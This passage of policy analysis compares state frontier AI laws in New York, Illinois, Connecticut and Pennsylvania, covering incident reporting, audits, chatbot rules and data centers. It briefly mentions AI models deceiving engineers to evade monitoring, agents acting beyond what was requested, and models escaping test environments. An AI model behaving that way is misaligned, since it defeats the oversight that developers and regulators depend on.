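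On December 19, 2025, Hochul signed the bill that legislators had passed in June (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*, 2025). She did so on the understanding that they would replace it in the new year. Gounardes introduced the replacement on January 8, and Hochul signed it on March 27, 2026. The June version was due to take effect 90 days after she signed it, on March 19. On a plain reading, the stricter June version was therefore in force for eight days, until the amendment moved the start date to January 1, 2027.

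### The approval memo

In the memo she issued when she signed the bill, Hochul mainly complained that it imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). She wrote that the amendments would have companies publish safety frameworks with "standardized criteria".

She had a point, because the June bill relied on words such as "reasonable", "appropriately" and "unreasonable risk" without saying how a company could tell whether it had done enough. Ranjit Singh of the research institute Data & Society told Transformer that much would depend on how the attorney general interpreted "reasonable". A company deciding whether to release a model would have had to guess, and could have been fined $10 million if it guessed wrong.

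But the amended law also lets a state office write rules, and that office could have clarified the original standards. Hochul removed them instead. A lack of specificity also doesn't explain the switch from spending to revenue, since $100 million in training costs is about as specific as $500 million in revenue.

Under the memo, developers may also describe the limits of what they know about incidents involving models that outsiders have modified, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). This should reassure companies that publish their models' weights, whose concerns had been a big part of the fight over SB 1047.

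### Three versions of the RAISE Act

Hochul did not publish her first draft, so the middle column relies on reporters who saw it or spoke to people who had. The last column follows the New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026).

| Subject | Passed in June 2025 | Hochul's draft, December 2025 | Signed on March 27, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with the main duties | Over $100 million spent on training frontier models | Annual revenue over $500 million | Annual revenue over $500 million |
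| Distilled models | Covered above $5 million in training cost | No special rule | No special rule |
| Safety plan | "Reasonable protections" that reduce the risk | How the company approaches the risk | "In detail", how the company handles the risk |
| Release at unreasonable risk | Prohibited | Not prohibited | Not prohibited |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or less if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 if life is in imminent danger |
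| Incidents without injury | Several kinds | Very few | Very few |
| New state office | None | None reported | In the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Start | 90 days after signing | Not reported | January 1, 2027 |

Copying California broadened the harm the law covers. The amended version lowers the threshold for a catastrophe from 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50, and includes harm from a model that escapes its developer's control. It also drops a passage that would have excused a developer for harm done by another person unless the developer was a "substantial factor" and the harm was foreseeable and preventable.

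### What the legislators won back

The 72-hour reporting deadline is an improvement on SB 53, which gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident. New York's deadline runs from when the company has enough facts for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. Suppose a developer's engineers find strong signs on a Monday morning that a model has been deceiving them to get around their monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The company must report by Thursday morning, even if the engineers need another week to be certain.

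The sponsors did not win back their definition of an incident, though, and that matters more than the deadline. New York now uses California's definition, which California officials decided did not cover the Hugging Face attack, so a similar attack in February 2027 could go unreported in New York too. The June bill would very probably have covered the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI's agents acted in ways nobody had requested and the company's controls had failed.

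The new office may be able to close this gap. California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to SB 53's definitions, but New York's office can write its own rules and may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the office's authority as broad. The office probably can't rewrite the statute's definition of a critical safety incident, but it might be able to ask for separate reports on stolen weights or escaped models. A company could challenge such a rule in court.

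The Department of Financial Services is a sensible place for the office because it regulates banks and insurers and already receives reports when hackers break into them. AI companies will pay for the office through fees, so it won't have to compete with schools for money every year.

New York also added a registration rule that California lacks. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a statement that names its owners, its New York offices and three people the state can contact. It must renew the statement every two years. The law does not let the office turn a company away for having a dangerous model, so the rule is not a license. The fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company the rule covers.

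The value of the changes to the safety plan is harder to judge. SB 53 requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each risk, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" the risk. *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck 2026) says the change of verb might make no practical difference. The words "in detail" are more useful, because the attorney general could argue that a vague framework breaks the law. But a company could comply by describing weak protections in detail, which it could not have done under the June bill.

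Two smaller losses got little attention. The amended law defines "deploy" as making a model available to somebody else, so a company's own use no longer counts. Its section on violations lists only fines, while the June bill also expressly allowed court orders. New York's attorney general can still ask a court to stop a business that repeatedly breaks the law, under an older, general power.

The sponsors called the result a victory. Gounardes described it as "an enormous win for the safety of our communities" in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), and told Route Fifty that New York had passed "the strongest law in the country". Bores was more measured, saying the deal proved "SB 53 is not the ceiling on AI safety". Berman and Oberfield, lawyers in private practice, thought the law did not go substantively further than California's.

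Gounardes's claim was defensible when he made it, because New York had the shorter deadline, the higher fines and the stronger regulator. California still had better protections for whistleblowers, whom the RAISE Act does not mention. New York's general whistleblower law narrows that gap, because it already protects employees and many contractors who report a substantial danger to public safety.

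### The argument for matching California

Hochul presented the law as "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states" in a statement quoted in Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* (2026). The industry group Tech:NYC (2025) thanked her for reducing "patchwork policy". IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic told The New York Times that similar laws in two big states were good for policy, though OpenAI still preferred a single federal standard.

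Matching laws save companies work. A developer can write one framework and one transparency report for each model and use them in both states. Under the June bill, it would also have had to apply two definitions of an incident while its engineers were responding to an emergency. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* expected the amendment to ease some of these problems.

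Governments also benefit when two states collect the same kinds of reports, because their officials can compare them. The amended law allows the office to share reports with other governments. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that New York send confidential reports to other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. A second attorney general can also enforce the same rules if the first is slow or short of staff.

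The main objection to copying SB 53 is that a copy adds little protection. A company that makes its model safer to comply with California's law makes it safer for everyone, whereas a copied privacy law gives a state's residents rights they did not have before. One of Lapowsky's sources said that SB 53 "was always meant to be a floor" and that Hochul's draft would turn it into a ceiling. If each state copies the last, the compromise Wiener accepted under the threat of another veto becomes the national rule.

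The case for one standard supports using the same forms and definitions, but it doesn't justify choosing the weaker standard. A company with a protocol good enough for the June bill could have published much the same document in California. The ban on unreasonable risk did not conflict with anything in SB 53. The revenue test doesn't reduce duplicate work for a company like Safe Superintelligence, because California's main duties don't apply to it either.

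Hochul could have defended her choice better on other grounds. A New York ban would have affected releases across the country, since few companies would build a model and then block New Yorkers from using it. There was also no agreed test for unreasonable risk. Both are serious arguments against the ban, but they have little bearing on the revenue test or the definition of an incident.

Duplication was also Hochul's complaint about SEQRA, and she may have seen a second set of AI rules similarly. But an apartment building that skips the state's environmental review still has to satisfy the town's land-use rules, while a company can publish a framework in California without anyone in government having checked its model.

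California's standard may also change. If the state's legislature adopts the stricter rules that Newsom's agency recommended in November 2026, Hochul will have matched a law that California has since tightened, and New York will have to decide again whether to follow.

### Preparing for January 2027

The new office is called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT. Hochul announced its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, on September 21, 2026, about 100 days before the law takes effect. Gilman, a technology lawyer and former head of compliance at the AI security company Theta Lake, will be deputy director (Spangler 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

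That was a late start for an office that will have to judge incident reports from the most advanced AI companies. Its work so far has been mostly administrative. DIGIT opened its registration website on November 10, Chip Dispatch reported, and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have until January 1 to register. The law authorizes the office to write rules but sets no deadline for them, and the office's first public report isn't due until January 2028.

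In September, Attorney General Letitia James's office publicized a website where technology workers can report dangerous or illegal AI development. On November 17 she announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

Hochul had become more outspoken by then. After the summer's escapes from AI companies' test environments, she called President Trump's approach to AI an "abdication of responsibility of epic proportions" and said the state could look into safeguards such as a kill switch. DIGIT could perhaps require companies to disclose whether they can shut down their models, but making them build a kill switch would almost certainly take another bill, because the law's rulemaking section mentions reporting and publication, not engineering.

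## Illinois, 2026: Pritzker signs a law requiring outside audits

JB Pritzker's top legislative goal for 2026 was to override local zoning across Illinois, but legislators refused. On July 6 he signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which requires the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year. California's legislators had dropped that requirement from SB 53, and New York's law doesn't include it. Pritzker signed SB 315 as passed, whereas Hochul had insisted on a rewrite of New York's bill.

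### The housing plan that stalled

In February, Pritzker announced a housing plan called Building Up Illinois Developments, or BUILD. Its most disputed provision would have allowed "middle housing", such as townhouses, two-flats and fourplexes, on nearly all land zoned for homes. The owner of an old house in a suburb of detached homes could have replaced it with four apartments without asking the town to change its zoning. According to Moore (2026), in *Pritzker’s spring wins come with caveats as BUILD, megaprojects bills stall*, the plan would also have legalized backyard homes statewide and set deadlines for towns to review plans and inspect buildings. If a town missed a deadline, a private inspector could have done the work. The Northwest Municipal Conference (2026), a group of suburban governments, also listed bills on apartment staircases and the fees that towns charge developers.

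The real estate industry supported BUILD, and the Illinois Municipal League, which represents cities and villages, opposed it. The Illinois AFL-CIO objected that private inspectors would take work from public employees, many of them union members. Pritzker promoted the plan on social media almost every week, and his campaign paid for advertisements, but the plan never reached a floor vote in either house. Many legislators had come from local government. Even Senator Cristina Castro, who sponsored the bill on developers' fees, said that a "one size fits all approach doesn't always work", according to WVIK (2026).

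Legislators did give Pritzker $250 million for grants to prepare building sites, fund middle housing and help some buyers with down payments. This was the part of BUILD furthest from the abundance agenda, because it spent money on housing without removing any of the rules that block it. Pritzker hoped to pass the rest in the fall session, but by mid-October state leaders were suggesting another delay (Reed, 2026, *Pritzker says housing supply, affordability plan may be delayed*).

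He also lost a bill that would have let the developers of very large projects, including a new stadium for the Chicago Bears, negotiate their property taxes. A version passed the House in April but did not have enough votes in the Senate.

Pritzker changed his mind about data centers. In 2019 he signed the law that created the state's tax incentives for them, and between 2020 and 2024 the state promised 27 data centers more than $983 million in tax relief, or about $36 million each. In 2026 he asked legislators to pause the incentives. When they didn't, he ordered the state's commerce department to stop granting new ones while he and the legislature worked out rules to protect "affordability" and natural resources. Supporters of a stricter bill, which would have made data centers supply and pay for their own renewable energy, complained to Moore that Pritzker's office had failed to engage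 with them. The pause is milder than Hochul's because companies can still build large data centers in Illinois, though without new state tax breaks.

### OpenAI and Anthropic back rival bills

State Senator Mary Edly-Allen, a Democrat, introduced an early version of the AI law in February. That bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026), included a plan for ILCompute, a public computing service much like California's CalCompute. The final law omits ILCompute, the only part of the bill that would have had the state build something.

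OpenAI and Anthropic were then supporting other bills. OpenAI backed SB 3444, which Senator Bill Cunningham, also a Democrat, had introduced on February 4, according to PPC Land. The bill would have protected a frontier developer from liability if its model contributed to 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The protection applied only if the developer had published a safety plan and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

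That standard would have been generous to developers. As the law professor Anat Lior told Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, courts usually don't consider a company's state of mind when it does something highly dangerous. If a demolition company's explosives damage a neighbor's house, the neighbor doesn't have to prove the company was reckless. Under SB 3444, the survivors of an AI catastrophe would have had to prove recklessness, mostly from documents held by the developer.

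Anthropic called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and supported SB 3261 instead. SB 3261 would have required safety plans and incident reports, and made developers liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress.

Neither company got its preferred bill. SB 315 has neither a liability shield nor rules on child safety, and it expressly preserves people's rights under existing law. Anthropic was the first AI developer to support it, according to a company statement published by the Illinois Senate Democrats. In April, OpenAI's representative told a Senate committee that the federal government was well placed to lead on frontier safety, but that Illinois, California and New York could help set a national direction. By the time the bill passed, OpenAI had endorsed it as "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws in the country", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's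 *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

OpenAI probably gave up little with its endorsement. It already had to follow most of the same rules in California and would soon have to in New York, so the main new burden was the audit.

### What the law requires

As enacted, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes much of its wording from California's SB 53. It keeps that law's compute and revenue thresholds and its rules on safety frameworks and transparency reports, and it defines catastrophic risk in nearly the same way.

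The three laws differ mainly on these points:

| Subject | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 if life is in imminent danger |
| Supervising office | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
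| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Registration with the state | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Whistleblower rules in the law | Yes | None | Yes |
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |

According to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), Illinois generally chose the stricter version where California's and New York's laws differ. It took the higher fines from New York and the whistleblower rules from California. Illinois also amended its general whistleblower law to protect any employee who reports a violation of the AI law in good faith, including employees who don't work on safety.

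New York is still stricter in two respects. Illinois copied California's looser wording on how a framework must describe each risk, and unlike New York, it didn't give its agency the power to add reporting rules. Illinois also adopted the narrow definition of a critical safety incident that left the Hugging Face attack unreported in California.

California has required the same companies to publish frameworks since January 2026, so Illinois's delay until 2028 matters less than it seems. It does postpone when the Illinois attorney general can start fining companies for breaking their frameworks.

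A developer may meet its duties in Illinois by following a federal standard that the state has approved as equivalent. The federal standard must require outside audits at least roughly as strict as those in Illinois, a condition that the other two states don't have, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). That condition would keep a weaker federal rule from replacing the audits by default, but Congress could still preempt the whole law.

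The law bars cities and counties from regulating frontier models, reserving that power to the state. Few towns had any reason to regulate frontier AI, and legislators who had refused to overrule towns on fourplexes were willing to do so here.

### How an audit works

Suppose an AI company promises in its framework to test every new model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and to let the head of safety delay a release. In 2028 the company releases three models but tests only two.

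The company chooses and pays its own auditor. Illinois doesn't license auditors or keep a list of approved ones. (California has a system for approving verifiers, but no company has to use one.) The auditor must show competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The law doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether an auditor could also sell the company consulting services.

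The company must let the auditor see everything reasonably necessary for the work, including the full versions of documents it published with redactions. The company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking.

The auditor then checks whether the company has complied with Section 10 of the law, which covers the framework, transparency reports, summaries of risks from internal use, and false statements. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but doesn't have to decide whether the framework is good enough or the models are safe. Nor does the auditor have to check whether the company reported incidents on time, because another section covers incident reporting.

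In this example, the auditor would find the untested model. If the lapse was material, the report would have to describe it, explain how it happened and include any recommendations for avoiding another. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have the power to carry out the framework. This assessment could show whether the head of safety was able to delay a release or learned about the third model only afterwards. The lead auditor signs the report.

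If the company receives the report on March 1, 2029, it has until March 31 to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and to send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency agency. The company makes the redactions itself, for reasons such as protecting trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety. DLA Piper pointed out that no state body has an explicit right to the full report. The law exempts any full reports in the state's possession from public records requests, so legislators apparently expected officials to obtain some, perhaps through a lawsuit.

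A bad report doesn't automatically lead to a penalty. The company can keep selling the untested model, and it doesn't have to adopt the auditor's recommendations. But it has violated its own framework, so the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for a later one. The first fine would be at most 0.2% of annual revenue, even for the smallest company that needs an audit. A company that refuses to hire an auditor faces the same fines.

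The audit is mainly useful to the attorney general as evidence. Without it, the state might never learn about the missing test unless an employee came forward. Customers and investors could also react to a bad report. The law firm Akerman compared SB 315 to securities law, under which companies must disclose information but the government doesn't decide whether their shares are a good investment.

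The law sets a deadline for publishing an audit report but not for finishing the audit. The duty to follow a framework begins on the same day as the duty to hire an auditor, so an auditor who started immediately would have almost no record to examine. The first useful reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

### The argument over the audits

NetChoice (2026), a technology trade group, told a House committee in May that companies would have to hire "non-existent auditors to perform undefined audits against non-existent standards". TechNet, another trade group, said auditors would be making "highly subjective determinations". The Center for American Entrepreneurship, which advocates for start-ups, warned of inconsistent or even meaningless audits in *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation*.

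They were right that there are no agreed standards for auditing the safety of frontier models. For this reason, California's legislators once planned to wait until 2030 to require audits, while Illinois allows only about 18 months from signing. NetChoice suggested studying whether audits were feasible before requiring them. Virginia has done roughly that. According to DLA Piper, its law requires officials to study the idea of independent verification organizations.

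An auditor doesn't need a settled science of AI safety to find out whether a company ran a test it had promised to run. NetChoice asked how anyone could tell whether a 0.1% chance of catastrophe was "unreasonable". That would have been a good question about SB 1047 or the first RAISE Act, but auditors in Illinois won't have to answer it because the enacted law doesn't ban models that pose an unreasonable risk. The trade groups have a stronger case on internal controls, because two competent auditors could easily disagree about whether a head of safety has enough authority.

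The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, which supports the law, is more concerned about vague frameworks than about the audit requirement. Its paper *Show Your Work* (2026) called the audit "relatively modest" and expected the 2028 deadline to encourage people to develop auditing methods. But some companies already publish statements such as "we may also solicit external expert input", which an auditor could never find them violating.

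The law may make this problem worse. Once an outsider checks every promise and the attorney general can fine a company for breaking one, its lawyers have a reason to make the promises less specific. The company in the example would have had a clean report if it had promised to test new models "where appropriate". Illinois officials would have little basis for objecting, since the law only requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each risk.

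Scott Wisor of Secure AI, an advocacy group that helped shape the bill, said that a company could do everything in its framework, have an auditor confirm it, and still release something dangerous (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). He also wanted outsiders to evaluate the models' risks and judge when the models were ready for release.

John Bailey took a more favorable view of this kind of law in October, in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the American Enterprise Institute's study of all three states. Such a view is somewhat unexpected from the institute, a Washington think tank that favors free markets. Bailey called mandatory transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow, and he valued it for holding developers to their safety commitments. Auditing a company against its own framework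 fits this reasoning, because the company can revise the framework as its technology changes.

The NYU center drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same law and wanted other states to go beyond disclosure by setting substantive standards for an adequate framework. Bailey's argument is strong against rules that prescribe a particular test, which might be useless a year later, but weaker against a general standard, such as a duty to test for biological weapons risks by whatever method is current. Without some standard of that kind, an auditor can find that a company broke its commitments, but not that the commitments were inadequate.

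### Why Pritzker signed it

At the signing, Pritzker blamed Congress and the president for failing to pass a similar law, saying many of them were "captive to special interests that profit from the industry having no regulation". He also argued that thoughtful guardrails could benefit both the industry and the public. JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026) quoted a description of Illinois as a leader in "responsible innovation and growth".

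Representative Daniel Didech, the House sponsor, said the dangers were not theoretical, citing a mass shooting inspired by AI and an attack on a city's water utility in which someone used AI systems. The shooting is a weak argument for this law. Its frameworks and audits deal with catastrophic risks, and a crime inspired by AI almost certainly falls outside the law's definition of those. The utility attack at least resembles the kind of disaster the law is meant to prevent. The summer's break-ins can't explain why the bill passed, because legislators voted in May, before AI companies disclosed them.

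Pritzker had little to gain from a veto. The Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to AnIntent's *Illinois SB 315 Requires Annual Third-Party Audits of Frontier AI Labs*, and an override would have taken only 36 senators and 71 representatives. His signature is therefore weaker evidence of his views than Newsom's veto of SB 1047 was of Newsom's. But Pritzker could have returned the bill with specific changes for legislators to accept or reject, and the trade groups had given him a list of complaints about the audits. He signed it unchanged ten days after legislators sent it to him.

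Pritzker's other legislation that year helps explain this. In the session when he tried to loosen zoning, he also won a ban on hidden fees, state power over home and car insurance rates, and a tax on social media companies. He was seeking a third term and considering a run for president, and these measures all let him tell voters that he was standing up to business on their behalf. He objected to building rules because they stopped people from putting up homes, and he did not extend that objection to regulation in general.

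Like SB 53, SB 315 does not require advance approval or allow private lawsuits, which make building rules such an obstacle. Pritzker could therefore sign the strictest of the three frontier laws without contradicting his case for BUILD, and his enthusiasm for building evidently did not make him lenient with AI companies.

Both measures also relied on private inspectors. Under BUILD, they would have taken over when a town was too slow, and unions objected because public employees already did that work. Illinois has no public employees who inspect frontier AI companies, so the auditors will not replace anyone.

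## Connecticut and Pennsylvania: Lamont and Shapiro on building and AI

Neither Ned Lamont nor Josh Shapiro has had to decide on a frontier AI law like those in California, New York and Illinois. Lamont resisted two broad AI bills in Connecticut, then signed a milder one in May 2026 that his office had helped write. Shapiro sped up permitting in Pennsylvania and recruited data centers, but later made the largest ones wait for their towns' approval. He also asked legislators for rules on AI chatbots, and they don't appear to have sent him any.

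### Maroney's bills of 2024 and 2025

State Senator James Maroney, a Democrat from Milford, is the main author of Connecticut's AI bills. His 2024 bill was the model for Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination. The Connecticut Senate passed the bill, but Lamont threatened a veto and the House never voted on it. Lamont did not want every state writing its own AI rules, and he feared that companies would avoid Connecticut if it went first.

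Maroney tried again in 2025 with a narrower bill. It passed the Senate easily, but Lamont's administration still considered it premature and too burdensome for business, and the House again declined to vote on it.

Lamont therefore never vetoed either bill. House leaders could have sent him one of them and made him choose in public. In 2025 Democrats held just over two thirds of the seats in both chambers, enough to override a veto if nearly all of them voted together.

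Lamont was willing to sign smaller measures. Recording Law's *Connecticut AI Laws and Regulation (2026)* (2026) lists a 2023 act that set up a group to recommend AI policies and a June 2025 act that added AI disclosures to companies' privacy notices.

### What Lamont signed in 2026

Maroney's third attempt, SB 5, passed the Senate 32 to 4 and the House 131 to 17, according to IBTimes UK's *Connecticut Lawmakers Pass Landmark Bill Banning AI Sex Chatbots for Minors* (2026). Lamont signed it on May 27, according to LegiScan's *CT SB00005* (2026). The Office of Governor Ned Lamont's *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Establishing Youth Online Safety Protections* (2026) credits the governor, Attorney General William Tong and Maroney with co-writing it. Lamont had once worried about states acting alone, but now said that Connecticut could "no longer wait for Washington", though he was talking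 mainly about children and social media.

The bill had changed at least as much as he had. Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026), lawyers at Holland & Knight, point out that its rules on hiring software require disclosure but not risk assessments, and it does not address "algorithmic discrimination".

If an employer in Hartford starts using software in 2028 to score 1,000 job applicants, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) will require the employer to write to each applicant before making a decision. The notice must name the software and explain its purpose, which kinds of personal data it will analyze, how it will assess that data and where the data came from. But these rules don't entitle rejected applicants to an explanation or a review by a person. Colorado's replacement law offers both in some form.

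SB 5 does give employers a reason to test their software voluntarily. An employer accused of discrimination can't defend itself by blaming the software, but a court may consider whether the employer tested it for bias, how good and recent the tests were, and what the employer did about the results.

Morrison Foerster (2026) lists frontier models among the law's subjects, and SB 5 borrows California's compute and revenue thresholds. But the law's section on frontier developers is about whistleblowers, with protections for safety staff and an anonymous reporting channel much like those in SB 53. The section doesn't require a safety framework, an incident report or an audit. The maximum fine of $1,000 per violation would be trivial for a company that size, so the attorney general's power to seek a court order is the more serious threat.

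The rules on companion chatbots, which hold personal conversations with users over time, are much more demanding. From January 2027, operators must have a way to detect signs of suicide risk and refer the user to help. A chatbot that could pass for a person must remind users under 18 every hour that it is not human. Operators must also take steps to prevent a chatbot from simulating loneliness or distress when a child tries to end a conversation.

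The law requires a chatbot operator who knows or has reason to believe that a user is under 18 to take measures that "meet or exceed industry standards" to prevent sexual conversations. An operator with good safeguards that failed once would have a defense. IBTimes UK described the law somewhat more strictly, as barring companies from offering minors any chatbot capable of sexual conversation.

Lamont's press release also overstates what the law does for AI companies. It says the bill establishes a "regulatory sandbox", a program that lets companies test new products under lighter rules. The law only orders state officials to plan one and to recommend any necessary legislation by January 1, 2028.

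Maroney dropped the duty to prevent discrimination, and Lamont stopped objecting to Connecticut acting before Congress did. Lamont got more of what he wanted, because the compromise left out the parts of the earlier bills that most worried businesses.

### Lamont's housing veto

Lamont treated housing much as he treated AI. In June 2025 he vetoed House Bill 5002, which would have set how much affordable housing towns had to plan and zone for. Suburban officials had objected to losing control of zoning, and Lamont argued that the state needed the towns' cooperation to get homes built. In a special session that November, legislators passed a revised version, House Bill 8002, and he signed it. The new law gave towns and regional councils a larger role in setting housing goals but still limited towns' power to require parking at small developments.

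In May 2024, Polis signed an AI bill closely related to the one that Lamont had threatened to veto, although Polis was much more willing than Lamont to overrule local governments on housing. If enthusiasm for building made governors wary of AI rules, Lamont should have been the easier of the two to persuade on AI.

The comparison is imperfect because Colorado's legislators had already passed their bill, so Polis had to sign it, veto it or let it become law without his signature, while Lamont could stop Maroney's bill with a warning. But Lamont was also cautious about state housing mandates, which makes it hard to attribute his caution on AI to the building agenda. A general reluctance to impose duties that businesses or towns strongly oppose would explain both.

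### Shapiro's permits and data centers

Shapiro began changing Pennsylvania's permitting system within weeks of taking office in January 2023. His executive order led to PAyback, a program that sets a deadline for each permit and refunds the application fee if the agency misses it. The fee is usually small compared with the cost of a delay, so the refund probably works more by embarrassing the agency than by compensating the applicant. In 2024 he created the PA Permit Fast Track Program, which coordinates the permits for large projects on a published schedule. He also signed a law that year letting applicants for some environmental permits pay for a review by a state-approved outside professional.

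The most prominent investment Shapiro recruited came from Amazon, which announced in June 2025 that it would spend at least $20 billion on data centers in Pennsylvania. Shapiro called it the largest private investment in the state's history.

Many other proposals were much less certain. In August 2026, public databases listed more than 100 data center projects in the state. According to the Pennsylvania Governor's Office's *Governor Shapiro Signs Executive Order Demanding Data Center Developers Comply* (2026), only 58 had discussed permits with the Department of Environmental Protection. Fifteen had applied for at least one, and five had every permit they needed for a first phase. Residents were already angry about the proposals, and in May Shapiro had visited the borough of Archbald to hear from people living near several planned sites.

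### The conditions on data centers

Shapiro announced the Governor's Responsible Infrastructure Development requirements, known as GRID, in his budget address on February 3, 2026. Under them, a data center developer must:

- pay the full cost of the new power plants, lines and other infrastructure the project needs;
- consult residents early enough for them to influence major design decisions;
- hire and train local workers and sign agreements that benefit the community;
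- meet strict environmental standards, including limits on water use.

Electricity prices were the most pressing of these issues. Pennsylvania belongs to PJM, a regional grid whose operator holds auctions to pay power plants for being available when demand peaks. *Executive Order 2026-05* (Pennsylvania Governor's Office, 2026) cites PJM's independent monitor, which attributed $29.4 billion, or 46%, of the costs in the last four auctions to data centers. Utilities across the region pass such costs on to their customers.

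In May Shapiro offered GRID as a voluntary standard. The Democratic-controlled state House passed a bill in June to write it into law, according to the Herald-Standard's *Three data center regulating bills headed to state Senate* (2026), but the Republican Senate did not take it up. July's state budget included only a reporting rule, which now requires data centers that use more than 10 megawatts to disclose their energy and water use every year. Aton (2026), in *Pennsylvania budget demands details on data centers*, noted that negotiators had left out more aggressive requirements.

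On August 18 Shapiro acted without the legislature, saying its inaction had left him "with no other option", as Columbia Gorge News (2026) reported. The outlet described his executive order as making GRID legally binding on developers and giving communities a veto. The second claim is close to the truth, because the state won't issue permits until the project has its local approvals. The first goes too far. The order offers developers of data centers above 25 megawatts a choice:

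| Subject | Developer signs a binding GRID agreement | Developer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the state's review | Can begin before the town decides | Only after the town approves and any water permissions are in place |
| Issue of permits | One by one, after the town approves | Only after the state has reviewed every application |
| PAyback deadlines and refunds | Apply once the town approves | Do not apply |
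| Sales tax exemption on equipment | Available | Not available |
| Fast Track program | Not available | Not available |

A developer who can wait may therefore refuse the GRID terms and still build, but it would lose the sales tax exemption. At Pennsylvania's 6% rate, that would add $60 million to a $1 billion server purchase. Withholding the exemption may also be the part of the order most open to a lawsuit, because legislators created the exemption and a developer could argue that the governor can't add conditions to it by himself.

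The order is weaker on the electricity costs that prompted it. The state's Public Utility Commission regulates what utilities charge, so Shapiro could only tell his energy counsel to ask the commission for rules that make data centers pay their share and lose power first in an emergency.

In the same order, Shapiro tells officials to look for ways to speed up permits for clean power plants and energy storage on previously developed land. The state's building trades unions supported the GRID terms. But he gave towns the kind of control over data center projects that supporters of the abundance agenda usually want to reduce. The association of township supervisors thanked him for giving towns that control.

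Shapiro's office blamed Senate Republicans for refusing to act on data centers, which was mostly fair. *Bipartisan bills set to fail as PA legislature wraps its session* (Caruso, Huangpu and White, 2026) listed several House bills that the Senate never passed, including one to let towns temporarily pause development. But in June the Senate passed its own measure to repeal the sales tax exemption. The House had also voted for repeal, though the chambers never agreed on a single bill. The reporting rule was the only data center regulation that legislators sent him that year.

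### Chatbots and the bills that reached Shapiro

In the same February address, Shapiro asked for laws on companion chatbots. He wanted companies to verify users' ages and get parents' consent, respond when children mentioned self-harm or violence, and remind users regularly that they weren't talking to a person. He also wanted to ban chatbots from producing sexual or violent material involving children.

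In the meantime, Shapiro used his existing powers. His administration set up a task force to review complaints about chatbots that pose as licensed health professionals, which is already illegal in Pennsylvania, and to refer cases to the attorney general, according to MyChesCo's *Shapiro Targets AI Bots in New Safety Push*.

Legislators in both parties supported chatbot rules but did not agree on a text. In March the Senate voted 49 to 1 for SB 1090, which aimed, among other things, to connect users who show signs of self-harm with crisis services (City & State PA, 2026). The House passed its own bill, HB 2006, by 133 to 70 on September 28, with 30 Republicans joining all 103 Democrats. The maximum fine was $100,000 a day for each violation, according to the Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *House passes kids’ chatbot safety bill but gets pushback on invasiveness* (2026). The fine for a ten-day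 violation could therefore reach $1 million, as high as the largest fine for a single violation of California's frontier law.

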